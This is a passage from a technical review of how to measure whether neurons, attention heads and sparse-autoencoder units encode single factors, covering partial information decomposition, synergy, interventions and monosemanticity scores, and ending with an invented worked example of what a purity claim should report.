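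Modularity (InfoM) and compactness (InfoC) can rank models in opposite orders. On 3DShapes, an autoencoder whose latents could take only a few values scored 0.95 on InfoM and 0.55 on InfoC, while β-TCVAE scored 0.61 and 0.62. A researcher who chose by compactness would pick β-TCVAE, even though its latents are more mixed. Hsu and colleagues note that no model can be perfect on both scores if it has more active latents than factors, and they prioritize modularity. Carbonneau and colleagues also preferred modularity for the two applications they considered.

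InfoM compares a latent with one factor at a time, so it has a weakness like MIG's. It gives the maximum score to a latent that encodes one factor along with the exclusive-or of two others.

*Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) also has separate scores for latents and factors. MIG is still used too, sometimes with other scores. *GDLAM* (2026), which studies representations of robot actions, reports MIG alongside Ridgeway and Mozer's modularity score and describes the two scores as complementary.

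### What should happen when factors are correlated?

Correlation between factors lowers MIG and UniBound even for an ideal representation. If one latent copies the type of fruit and another copies its colour, MIG and UniBound are both 0.47. Almudévar and Ortega avoid this with a score called sufficiency, which is I(A;F)/H(A) for the best latent, with nothing subtracted. Type and colour then both score 1.

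They trained 36 encoders on each of three image datasets and introduced correlations between the factors during evaluation. Sufficiency continued to track how accurately a classifier could predict a factor from a single latent, while the other scores tracked it much less closely as the correlations grew. This isn't very surprising, because sufficiency and that accuracy measure almost the same thing. Sufficiency, like UniBound, gives a perfect score to a latent that holds two whole factors.

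*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the latent instead. Its T-MEX score tests whether each latent is independent of each factor once all the other factors are known, then counts the results that differ from what the researcher expected. The fruit latents pass, and the test also detects an exclusive-or of two factors, since each factor matters once the other is known. But each result is only yes or no, so with enough data a trace of a second factor counts as much as an equal mixture.

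T-MEX fails when the factors determine one another. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a circuit whose factors are temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines resistance, and voltage is current times resistance, so any three of the factors determine the fourth. A latent that tracks voltage perfectly is therefore independent of each factor given the other three, and under T-MEX it would count as measuring none of them.

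Joshi and colleagues tested MIG, T-MEX and several other scores, though not UniBound, against four requirements: a score shouldn't depend on correlations between factors, should detect when a missing factor is redundant, shouldn't change merely because there are more latents, and should be near zero for random latents. No score met all four. MIG failed the first three and partly met the last.

The first requirement conflicts with what Almudévar and Ortega want for mixed encoders. Joshi and colleagues want a mixed encoder's score to stay the same as the factors become more correlated, whereas Almudévar and Ortega want it to improve, as the share in the conditional test does. Both agree that a pure encoder should get the maximum score however correlated the factors are. This conflict doesn't arise with data in which every combination of factors is equally common, as in dSprites.

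## Single neurons and attention heads: what has been measured

The scores for autoencoders compare latent variables with labelled factors, but most decompositions of neurons and attention heads don't include any. What it means to call a neuron "synergistic" therefore depends on what the researchers used as the target and the sources. Neuroscientists have come closest to testing purity, using recordings from living animals.

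### Mixed selectivity in recorded cells

A neuron with pure selectivity responds to only one variable, such as the colour of a picture, and a neuron with mixed selectivity responds to several, such as colour and shape. The mixing is linear if the effects add up, so that a change of colour alters the firing rate by the same amount whatever the shape, and nonlinear if the effect of colour depends on the shape. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* gives the extreme example of a neuron that responds to only one combination of features, like the neurons in the hippocampus that respond to Jennifer Aniston.

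Interpretability researchers mostly regard mixed neurons as an obstacle, but many neuroscientists think the brain benefits from them. Suppose a brain area has neurons for A, for B, and for "A and B". A downstream neuron can then compute the exclusive-or of A and B as A + B − 2(A and B), which no weighted sum of A and B alone can equal. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (Johnston, Palmer and Freedman, 2020) argues that nonlinear mixing also helps unreliable neurons transmit information reliably.

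It is unclear how common linear mixed selectivity is. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* describes it as marginal in recordings, but *Reconciling persistent and dynamic hypotheses of working memory coding in prefrontal cortex* found that most of the mixed cells combined location and reward by addition.

Kira, Safaai and colleagues (2023), in *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons*, trained mice on an exclusive-or task. A mouse ran down a virtual corridor with black or white walls, and after a short delay it had to turn towards the side that now showed the same colour. The correct direction depended on the combination of the remembered colour and the current layout. In three areas at the back of the cortex, Kira and colleagues classed 640 cells as mixed, 350 as purely selective for the remembered colour and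 568 as purely selective for the layout. Many mixed cells fired mainly for one of the four combinations of colour and layout. On a nonlinearity index from 0 to 1, the mixed cells averaged 0.56 and the two pure groups 0.25 and 0.32, while shuffled data gave 0.20.

This index doesn't measure synergy. A cell that fires on just one of the four combinations and a cell that computes the exclusive-or both score 1, but under BROJA, synergy makes up 62% of the first cell's information and all of the second's. Kira and colleagues measured information with likelihood ratios from a fitted model and didn't use PID.

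In *Evaluating theories of neural information integration during visual search*, Leite, Adeli and colleagues (2024) used PID with the cell as the target and labelled factors as the sources, the arrangement a test of purity needs. They analysed 113 cells from the superior colliculus, which controls eye movements, in two monkeys searching a grid of red and green disks for a reward. The factors were whether the monkey had already looked at a disk, whether the disk had the target colour, and whether it stood out from its neighbours. Leite and colleagues sorted the firing rates into four levels and applied I_min at each moment.

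| Type of cell | Number |
|---|---|
| Specialised: unique information about one factor, no marked synergy | 25 |
| Decision variable: synergy between previous looks and target colour | 13 |
| Code-switching: encodes different things at different moments | 13 |
| Other combinations of factors | 4 |
| Unclassified | 58 |

These counts are exploratory, because Leite and colleagues tuned the thresholds by hand after looking at plots and didn't correct for the number of tests. I_min also gives the two-bit copy a full bit of synergy, so a cell that recorded previous looks and target colour side by side could be misclassified as a "decision variable" cell. The specialised group is less affected by this problem because I_min describes pure features correctly, although a weak second factor could still fall below the threshold.

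Recordings often contain too little data for partial information decomposition. In *Computational mechanisms for temporal integration in the anterior claustrum*, researchers studied which neurons combine a conditioned stimulus with the opening of a door. Their recordings lacked the necessary repeated trials, so they trained a recurrent network as a model of the brain area and decomposed the information about its neurons' activity instead, with the two events as sources.

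### Networks that learn several tasks

Proca and colleagues (preprint 2022, journal article 2024) instead used neurons in one layer as the sources and the whole next layer as the target. They took the neurons two at a time, averaged over the pairs, and expressed each atom as a share of the mutual information. MMI and I_min gave consistent results. The networks had only one or two hidden layers of ten neurons.

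Proca and colleagues trained some networks to copy the first of two input bits and others to compute exclusive-or. They varied the amount of dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training. Dropout increased redundancy on both tasks, presumably because a network that may lose any neuron has to store important information more than once.

They then removed neurons from the trained networks. Removing the most synergistic neurons first did more damage than removing the least synergistic first, especially for exclusive-or. With dropout, the copying networks kept working until more than half of their neurons were removed, but the exclusive-or networks remained sensitive to the loss of synergistic neurons.

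In a simulated 3D world, agents had to move forwards or backwards according to the exclusive-or of two barriers. Synergy rose when the agents moved on to a version with three barriers, even though they didn't learn it perfectly. Synergy stayed level when only the distance they had to walk changed.

In the last experiment, recurrent networks learned pairs of decision tasks. In each task, the network reported which of two stimuli was stronger, and the stimuli arrived through one of two sets of input channels, called modalities. When both tasks used the same modality, learning them in alternation or one after the other made little difference. When they used different modalities, alternation produced higher accuracy and more synergy, while networks that learned the tasks in sequence partly forgot the first one. Proca and colleagues conclude that synergy helps networks combine information from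 several modalities.

MMI allows a less interesting explanation. If one neuron copies A, another copies B, and the next layer records both bits, MMI and I_min assign one bit of synergy, as they do for any two-bit copy, although nothing has combined the factors. If both neurons copy A instead, synergy is zero. So a network that has separate, pure neurons for each modality will show more synergy than one that needs only one modality. BROJA would class the separate bits as unique information, so repeating the analysis with it would help decide between the explanations.

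The removal experiment has a similar weakness. For a pair of neurons, MMI synergy is the information that the less informative neuron adds to the more informative one. Neurons with high MMI synergy therefore tend to hold information that their neighbours lack, and we would expect removing them to hurt performance whether or not the network combines information across neurons.

### Does nonlinear mixing imply synergy?

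Proca and colleagues predict that neurons with nonlinear mixed selectivity are synergistic, and that purely selective neurons have mostly unique and redundant information. They leave testing this prediction about the brain to future work. Small examples show that neither part of the prediction holds in general.

In the paper's setup, two pure neurons that copy A and B have only synergistic information about a next layer that computes their exclusive-or, as in the earlier example with a class label. If instead one neuron computes the exclusive-or, the other is unrelated noise, and the next layer copies the first neuron, then the first neuron's one bit of information about the next layer is entirely unique, even though that neuron mixes A and B as nonlinearly as possible.

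The prediction does somewhat better if the neuron is the target and the factors are the sources, because exclusive-or is then pure synergy. But the adding neuron is linear and also has synergy. In the other direction, consider a neuron with activation 2^A × 3^B, where A and B are independent fair bits:

| A | B | Activation | Logarithm (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
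| 0 | 1 | 3 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 2.58 |

B raises the activation by 2 when A is 0 and by 4 when A is 1, so the mixing is nonlinear. But each combination of A and B gives a different activation, so this is the two-bit copy with relabeled outputs, and the BROJA synergy is zero.

The last column shows why a better redundancy measure won't make the prediction hold. Taking the logarithm makes the mixing linear, since B now always adds 1.58. But if a measure is invariant to re-encoding, taking the logarithm can't change any atom, so the measure can't distinguish linear from nonlinear mixing. It can still distinguish pure from mixed selectivity, because that distinction doesn't depend on the scale. The prediction might hold as a tendency in real networks, but testing this would require measuring selectivity and synergy in the same neurons.

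### Neurons trained on information goals

Researchers can also use the atoms to decide what a neuron should learn. Makkeh, Graetz and colleagues (2023), in *A General Framework for Interpretable Neural Learning*, built networks of "infomorphic" neurons. Each neuron has a receptive input, which it processes, and a contextual input, which guides its learning. The neuron's output is the target and the two inputs are the sources. The neuron adjusts its own connections to increase

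G = γ₁R + γ₂U_receptive + γ₃U_context + γ₄S + γ₅H_residual,

where H_residual is the entropy that neither input explains. The researcher chooses the weights γ, so the neuron's role is part of the design. Makkeh and colleagues used shared exclusions, because training requires a differentiable measure.

In one experiment, ten neurons each received pictures of handwritten digits, with the label for one digit as context. Each neuron was trained mainly for redundancy, so it learned to signal the information shared by the picture and its label. The network classified 89.7% of new digits correctly. Logistic regression reached 91.9%, which is effectively the network's upper limit because each neuron computes the same formula as logistic regression when the label is absent.

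Another experiment produced pure features without labels. Eight neurons received pictures made of eight horizontal bars, each present half the time, and each neuron's context was the output of the other seven. Each neuron was trained to encode unique information about the picture, meaning information the other neurons didn't supply. Almost every neuron came to encode a different bar. When two neurons encoded the same bar, their unique information was low and their redundancy was high.

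The goal of maximising unique information is defined without reference to the bars, but the set-up helped a great deal in making the neurons pure. The bars were independent, there was one neuron for each, and a neuron that responds to a weighted sum of pixels can't compute the exclusive-or of two bars. A more flexible neuron could supply a full new bit by encoding that exclusive-or, so maximising unique information need not make neurons pure.

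*What should a neuron aim for?* adds a third input from neurons in the same layer, so that a neuron can be trained to encode information that the picture shares with the label but that its neighbours don't yet encode. With 100 hidden neurons, this intuitive goal gave 92.8% accuracy on digits, and an automatic search over the weights of the goal's 19 terms raised this to 94.9%. Only four of those terms were crucial. With 2,000 hidden neurons, the network reached 97.5%, compared with 98.0% for ordinary backpropagation.

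These goals are easy to state in words, but we can't tell from them what a hidden neuron represents. A neuron that encodes information shared by the picture and the label might respond to loops, or to both 3s and 8s. *What should a neuron aim for?* says that its method shows what kind of processing a class of problems requires, whereas most interpretability research studies how a network solves a particular task.

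The approach has been most successful for memory. A Hopfield network stores patterns in the connections among its neurons and can restore a pattern from a damaged copy. The classical learning rule stores about 14 patterns per 100 neurons, and Makkeh and colleagues reached 35. Blümel and colleagues simplified the neurons and trained each one to maximise the redundancy between the input from other neurons and the correct value. This raised the capacity to 159, and tuning the weights on the other atoms raised it to 170, compared with a theoretical limit of 200.

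PID wasn't essential to this result. Simply maximising the mutual information between a neuron's output and the correct value gave 162 patterns, compared with 170 for the tuned PID goal. Blümel and colleagues reply that this mutual information is the sum of redundancy and one unique part, and that redundancy supplies nearly all of it as long as the memory works. Redundancy therefore explains well why the simpler goal succeeds, but an engineer who ignored PID would lose only the eight patterns gained by tuning.

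### Synergy between attention heads

Attention heads in language models collect information from earlier tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass it on as a vector. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) studied how pairs of heads carry information through time. They gave models prompts such as grammar corrections and simple sums, let them generate 100 tokens, and recorded the length (L2 norm) of each head's output vector at every token, which produced a series of 100 numbers for each head.

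For each pair of heads, the sources are the two numbers at one token and the target is the pair of numbers at the next. An extension of PID also decomposes the target, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 atoms. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues used two of these atoms, the information that is synergistic at both tokens and the information that is redundant at both. They averaged each over all the pairs that include a given head, ranked the heads on both averages, and subtracted one rank from the other. Their methods section gives the formula for I_min, but *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, by Riedl and Rosas, describes the study as using MMI. The two measures can differ here because the target has two dimensions.

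In models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, attention heads in the middle layers ranked as the most synergistic, and those in early and late layers as the most redundant. DeepSeek V2 Lite showed the same pattern among its experts, sub-networks that the model activates selectively. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually.

Switching off heads in order of synergy changed the models' predictions more than doing so in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads also reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding it to random or redundant heads. But the synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of synergy from that of position. Random heads from the same layers would be a better control.

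Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also fine-tuned a small mathematics model, updating only half of its heads. With reinforcement learning, updating the synergistic half worked better than updating a random half (Hedges' g of about 1.4) or the redundant half (about 5.0). Hedges' g is the difference between average scores, measured in standard deviations. Each condition had only five runs, and g can be large even for a modest gain in accuracy if scores vary little between runs. With supervised fine-tuning, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

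None of this shows whether a head encodes one factor, because the analysis doesn't include any factor as a variable. A vector's length also leaves out most of its content. If a head writes a vector in one direction for singular nouns and an equally long vector in another direction for plurals, the analysis can't detect the difference. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that using the length is a simplification.

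Even if the length captured everything, pure heads could produce synergy over time. Suppose one head's length tracks A and another's tracks B, both bits that vary from token to token. At each step, A and B usually either both flip or both stay the same, with equal chances, and one rarely flips alone. Neither head's current value alone then helps predict the two heads' values at the next token. But whether A and B are equal usually stays the same, so the two heads together provide nearly one bit about their joint future, and all of it is synergistic at both tokens. If two heads instead track the same slowly changing mixture of A and B, their information is redundant. This analysis would therefore rank the pure heads as synergistic and the mixed heads as redundant.

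Mechanistic Validity's *Partial Information Decomposition*, a guide to interpretability methods, proposes another way to apply the decomposition to attention heads. The sources are two heads from a known circuit, and the target is the model's output on a task. The decomposition then shows whether the heads duplicate each other or work jointly. According to the guide, high synergy doesn't prove that removing one head would destroy performance. This method can help explain a circuit, but again it leaves out the factors that a head encodes.

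### The case for a common language

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas argue that AI researchers need PID because they use "synergy" for too many things. Interpretability researchers may use the word for interactions between heads or for superposition, while researchers who study teams of AI agents use it to mean that a team outperforms its members. Riedl and Rosas propose that, in all these fields, a system's behaviour should count as emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about an outcome that matters for the task.

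One of Riedl and Rosas's examples is a game in which ten language-model agents each propose a number and the sum has to match a hidden target. The interaction between synergy and redundancy predicted success, though neither did by itself. Riedl and Rosas take this to mean that a good team needs both shared goals and different roles. They answer the objection that simpler measures would do by arguing that PID needn't replace those measures and that its vocabulary clarifies what each one captures.

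The studies in this table all report redundancy, unique information or synergy. These shared terms are useful, but they don't make the results comparable by themselves, because the studies are about different things.

| Study | Target | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Leite and colleagues | One recorded cell | Three labelled factors |
| Proca and colleagues | The next layer | Pairs of neurons |
| Makkeh and colleagues | One neuron | Its two kinds of input |
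| Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | Two heads at the next token | The same heads now |

Riedl and Rosas accept that the theory doesn't dictate the parts, the target, the timescale or the redundancy measure. A shared language will help only if researchers justify these choices and check that their results hold under other choices, as Riedl and Rosas ask.

Within AI models, Riedl and Rosas discuss applications to attention heads, experts, small networks and the prompts of image generators. They don't mention decomposing a sparse-autoencoder unit with labelled concepts as the sources, although researchers already score such units against concepts in other ways. The design that Leite and colleagues used for brain cells would apply directly to these units, and researchers can run far more repeated trials on a language model than on a monkey.

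## Testing a verdict with interventions and other purity scores

An experiment like the one Leite and colleagues ran on brain cells would show which factors a sparse-autoencoder unit depends on in a particular dataset, but not how the network computes the unit's activation or whether later layers use it. To find that out, researchers have to change something and observe the effect.

### What the joint distribution leaves open

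Suppose that cats and cars never appear in the same picture in our dataset. One neuron fires if a picture contains a cat or a car, another fires if it contains exactly one of the two, and a third counts how many of the two it contains. All three neurons have identical activations on this dataset, so their atoms are identical too, but they would respond differently to a picture containing both a cat and a car. Liardi and colleagues note that different mechanisms can produce the same probability distribution up to relabelling, in which case statistics alone can't distinguish them. Jansma (2025), in *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components*, argues that any measure of causation must therefore involve interventions.

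A feature can also carry a factor that the network doesn't use. In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained the small language model GPT-2 on questions about relations between people, such as who is the classmate of Barbara's mentor. They tracked its training with a sparse autoencoder that reserved one unit for each of 20 relations. The reserved units soon identified the relations correctly, but the model's accuracy on held-out questions rose only later, so for a while the model had the information without using it reliably. But they trained the reserved units with labels, so the model itself may not have had a separate feature for each relation.

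### Changing one factor and holding the rest fixed

The intervention that matches the conditional test is to change B in the input, keep everything else the same, and record F. With all four versions of an input, we can also calculate an interaction:

interaction = F(both) − F(A only) − F(B only) + F(neither)

The interaction is −1 for the neuron that fires for a cat or a car, −2 for the one that fires for exactly one of them, 0 for the one that adds them, and +1 for a neuron that fires only when both are present. It can therefore separate additive from non-additive mixing, which no decomposition that is invariant to re-encoding can do. It doesn't measure purity, because the adding neuron scores 0 even though it depends on both factors.

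Jansma builds a full decomposition from interventions. A factor's causal power is the largest difference that setting it can make to the average outcome. The redundant part is the smaller of the two factors' separate powers, as in MMI, and the other parts follow from the usual equations. Suppose A and B are independent and each is present with probability p. If a neuron fires when either is present, setting A changes its average activation by 1 − p and setting both factors changes it by 1, so the redundant part is 1 − p and the synergistic part is p. If the neuron fires only when both are present, the redundant part is p and the synergistic part is 1 − p.

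If p is 1%, the causal power of the neuron for two rare things is 99% redundant, while that of the red-car neuron is 99% synergistic. Ordinary PID could barely distinguish them. This advantage disappears at p = ½, where both neurons have equal amounts of redundant and synergistic causal power. Taking a minimum also causes the same problem as in MMI, because half the adding neuron's causal power counts as synergistic even though the effect of A doesn't depend on B.

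Jansma also tried the method on a sentiment classifier by adding words to phrases such as "this movie is". In "horribly bad", the two words had mostly redundant effects. In "not bad", they had strong synergy, and in "really bad", the effect came from "bad" alone. We could test a feature the same way by recording its activation instead of the sentiment score.

Interventions and the conditional test can disagree, and the disagreements are informative.

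| Information B adds once A is known | Effect of changing only B | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | F ignores B |
| None | F changes | B hardly varied independently of A in the data |
| Some | None | B stands in for an unlisted factor |
| Some | F changes | F is mixed |

This test works only if the edits are clean. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) swapped patches in photographs. They chose ten neurons in the image classifier ResNet-50 whose strongest activations fell into distinct clusters, and replaced the patch that excited each neuron most. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation by 0.15 on average, relative to the neuron's typical range. Patches from the neuron's other cluster lowered it, and so did patches from an unrelated neuron. The drop with the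 other cluster's patches is odd if the neuron detects both clusters, since replacing a cat's face with a car front should leave such a neuron active. Perhaps the patch has to fit its surroundings.

### Suppressing or amplifying the feature

We can test whether the network uses a feature by suppressing it and seeing which behaviours change. If F is pure with respect to A and the network uses it, performance should drop on tasks that depend on A but not on those that depend only on B. If nothing changes, the network may not use F, or a near-duplicate may be supplying the same information, so it helps to suppress the duplicates as well.

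Setting units to zero can be too crude an intervention. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) tried to remove single concepts from two language models. They scored each attempt by the loss of accuracy on the target concept minus the average loss on other concepts. Setting the most relevant units to zero worked better with autoencoder units than with the model's own neurons in only 19 of 40 comparisons, but a gentler method did so in 38 of 40. The gentler method uses the strength of each activation to estimate the probability that the target concept caused it, then reduces the activation by that fraction. If a unit responds weakly to sport and strongly to business, this method can remove one concept and mostly spare the other. These interventions changed many units at once, so we can't infer from them whether any particular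 unit is pure.

Yang and colleagues amplified single units instead. They trained GPT-2 on the biographies of 1,000 invented people and reserved one autoencoder unit for each of six question types, such as birth date and university. For example, they then asked for a person's birth date while amplifying the university unit, and counted a success if the model named that person's university. The table compares how often these swaps succeeded with how often the most active reserved unit matched the question type, on wordings the autoencoder hadn't seen.

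| Training | Unit matches question type | Swap succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 91% | 85% |
| Without the penalty for correlation with other units | 69% | 5% |
| Without the loss for predicting the answer | 17% | 72% |

The chance rate for matching the question type is 17%. So units can track a concept fairly well without controlling the answer, and units that don't track the concept at all can still control the answer. However, the result in the last row required an amplification of 100, compared with 2 for the full method.

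Zhang and Wang found another mismatch in an autoencoder trained on the language model Pythia-160M. One unit fired 316 times, on "the", and another fired 57 times, on possessives such as "whose". They fired together only seven times, but adding either unit's output direction to the model's activations made the word "aim" more likely by a similar amount (0.56 and 0.61 logits on average). Judging by this effect, the two units are nearly the same feature, even though they would count as separate features based on when they fire.

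Zhang and Wang call this feature sharding. They suggest that a concept such as colour could also split into units that each fire only when colour matters in a particular context. If colour and context were both on the factor list, the conditional test would class such a unit as mixed, even though it adds only colour to the model's activations.

### Scores that use concept labels

Most researchers who assess autoencoder units use scores designed for the purpose. Fereidouni and colleagues measure how much a unit's activations differ between k labelled concepts:

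separability = √( [H(mixture) − average H(F|concept)] / log₂ k )

The mixture is the distribution of activations when all concepts are equally common. The part in square brackets is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which here equals the mutual information between F and the concept label. The score is therefore higher for a more informative unit, whether or not the unit is pure. Suppose the four concepts are the four combinations of two fair bits, A and B. A unit that copies A scores 0.71, and so does one that computes the exclusive-or of A and B. The adding neuron scores 0.87, and a unit that records both bits scores the maximum of 1.

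On a set of news articles with four topics, autoencoder units distinguished the topics better than neurons in Gemma 2 2B did. The average separability was 0.37 for the neurons, 0.65 for an autoencoder with about 16,000 units, and 0.71 for one with about 65,000. Some of the gain may come from a rule that gives a score of 1 to any unit whose activations all belong to one concept, since a unit that fires only once in the sample also gets that score.

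Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, start with a concept and find the unit that predicts it best. Their Feature Monosemanticity Score is

FMS = accuracy × (local + global) / 2.

Accuracy is how well that unit alone predicts the concept. The local term is high if removing the unit hurts prediction, and the global term is high if adding other units barely helps. In Härle and colleagues' published code, the global term is 1 minus the average gain in accuracy as a decision tree is given more units. The paper's main result is that training with concept labels makes units more monosemantic and allows finer control of the model, in tests on toxicity, writing style and private attributes.

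FMS takes the concept as its target, so like UniBound it mostly measures compactness. The mixed feature F = 2A + B can get the maximum score for A, because a single threshold on F predicts A perfectly. A unit that computes the exclusive-or of two factors predicts neither factor better than chance, so FMS doesn't detect it unless the combination is a labelled concept.

Yang and colleagues used the mutual information gap (MIG), the difference in mutual information between the two most informative units for each concept. For the six question types, MIG was 0.173 with concept supervision and 0.000 without it. For the 20 relations, it was 0.035 with supervision and 0.004 without it.

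The zero doesn't mean that the unsupervised units were mixed. Two pure units that each fire for a different half of the university questions would also give a gap of zero for that concept, and Yang and colleagues themselves attribute the zero to information being spread over many units. Nor does the supervised score of 0.173 tell us how pure the reserved units are. (Six perfect on-off detectors for equally common question types would score 0.93.)

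### Scores that compare the inputs activating a unit

One can check without labels whether the inputs that activate a unit resemble each other. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) does this with the MonoSemanticity score. A separate image model turns each picture into a vector, and the score is the average similarity between pairs of pictures, weighted by how strongly both activate the unit. In the image model CLIP, the best original neuron in every layer tested scored 0.01. The best autoencoder units scored at least 0.57 even with no more units than neurons, and 1.00 with 64 times as many units as neurons.

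When people were shown sets of pictures from two units, they judged the higher-scoring set more focused on one concept in 79% of cases. Their agreement with the score ranged from 56% when the two scores were less than 0.1 apart to 94% when they were 0.8 to 0.9 apart.

However, the score depends on the image model that supplies the vectors. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, found that the average similarity between pictures was 0.52 with CLIP and only 0.07 with another model, DINOv3. CLIP accordingly gave higher monosemanticity scores. Their alternative, the Tversky score, needs only the autoencoder's activations. It describes each picture by the set of units that are active above their usual average, and measures the overlap between two pictures as

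overlap = shared units / (shared units + units active in only one picture).

A unit's score is the average overlap between pictures that activate it. For autoencoders trained on DINOv3, this score had a correlation above 0.75 with the older MonoSemanticity score in 16 of 18 configurations. One unit that responded to a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food scored 0.05 on overlap, compared with about 0.3 on MonoSemanticity.

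Both scores should be high for a red-car unit and low for a cat-or-car unit, which PID often can't tell apart. But they would probably also be low for a unit that encodes only red, because red things can otherwise have little in common.

Gupta and Kumar look directly for separate clusters among the 50 image patches that activate a neuron most. Their Polysemanticity Index multiplies three scores: how well the patches form clusters, how well the clusters match class labels, and how clearly each cluster matches one text description. They compare each score with a null model before multiplying. For a late layer of ResNet-50, the index distinguished real neurons from the null with an AUROC of 0.987, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

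I am not sure how to interpret that figure, because the null model for clustering, as Gupta and Kumar describe it, rotates all the patch vectors together. This preserves every distance between them, so it shouldn't change the clusters. They also acknowledge that using only the top patches can miss a second meaning that appears at moderate activations.

Zhang and Wang's framework requires that each unit represent one concept and each concept have one unit, that the units together cover all the concepts, that none is dead, and that few are active at once. To test whether a unit has one meaning, they have a language model write an explanation of the unit from the examples that activate it most strongly. Another model then uses only that explanation to rank three new examples by how strongly they activate the unit. Guessing would give the right order 17% of the time. Across more than 600 autoencoders,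 the rankings were right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of units with the largest average share of the activation, and 64.1% for the rest. The gap is small, but it persisted when Zhang and Wang matched units by how often they fired.

This test measures how well words can describe a unit. A unit with two meanings can still score well if its explanation, such as "cat faces or car fronts", is accurate.

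| Score | Needs, besides activations | Result for a unit that depends on A and B jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Concept separability | Concept labels | Exclusive-or can score the same as a pure copy |
| Feature Monosemanticity Score | Concept labels | Misses exclusive-or unless it is a labelled concept |
| MonoSemanticity score | An image model | High for "both", usually lower for "exactly one" |
| Tversky score | Nothing | High for "both", usually lower for "exactly one" |
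| Polysemanticity Index | Class labels, an image and text model | One cluster for "both", probably two for "exactly one" |
| Ranking test | Two language-model roles, explainer and judge | High if the explanation states the rule |

None of these scores can replace the conditional test, because none measures what B adds once A is known. The scores without concept labels are still useful for finding meanings that nobody thought to list. (Some measures have a different purpose altogether. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate how much superposition there is in a whole layer, which doesn't tell us which units are mixed.)

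### What to report with a claim of purity

A reader needs enough detail to see what a claim of purity depends on. In an invented example, an autoencoder unit fires on 90% of English legal passages, 60% of French legal passages, and 2% of other passages in either language.

| Item to report | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Factor list | Topic (law or other) and language (English or French) |
| Direction | Target: whether the unit fires in the passage. Sources: topic and language |
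| Data | 40,000 independent passages, 10,000 for each combination |
| Conditional mutual information | Language adds 0.046 bits once topic is known (95% interval 0.042 to 0.049), a share of 8.6% |
| Atoms under BROJA | Redundancy 0.017, unique to topic 0.468, unique to language 0, synergy 0.046 |
| Atoms under shared exclusions | Redundancy 0.229, unique to topic 0.256, unique to language −0.212, synergy 0.257 |
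| Null model | 1,000 shuffles of language within each topic, none above 0.001 bits |
| Input intervention | Translating 500 English legal passages into French: the unit fires on 89% of them, compared with 90% before |
| Suppression | Predictions get worse on legal text in both languages, but not on other French text |

The two measures give very different atoms, but language's unique information and the synergy add up to the same total apart from rounding. Describing this unit as substantially synergistic therefore depends on choosing shared exclusions. MMI would be a poor second measure here because its atoms are identical to BROJA's. Liardi and colleagues also recommend measures whose atoms change only slightly when the data change slightly, since real samples are noisy. BROJA and shared exclusions both qualify.

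The unit would pass a 10% cut-off, but the null model shows that the information from language isn't a sampling accident. Translating the passages barely changes the unit's response, which suggests that it responds to some other difference between the English and French passages. Perhaps the English legal passages are mostly about trials and the French ones about contracts. The researcher should add the branch of law to the factor list and repeat the analysis. Until then, they can claim only that the unit mainly tracks legal text and hardly responds to language itself, but may favour some kinds of law.
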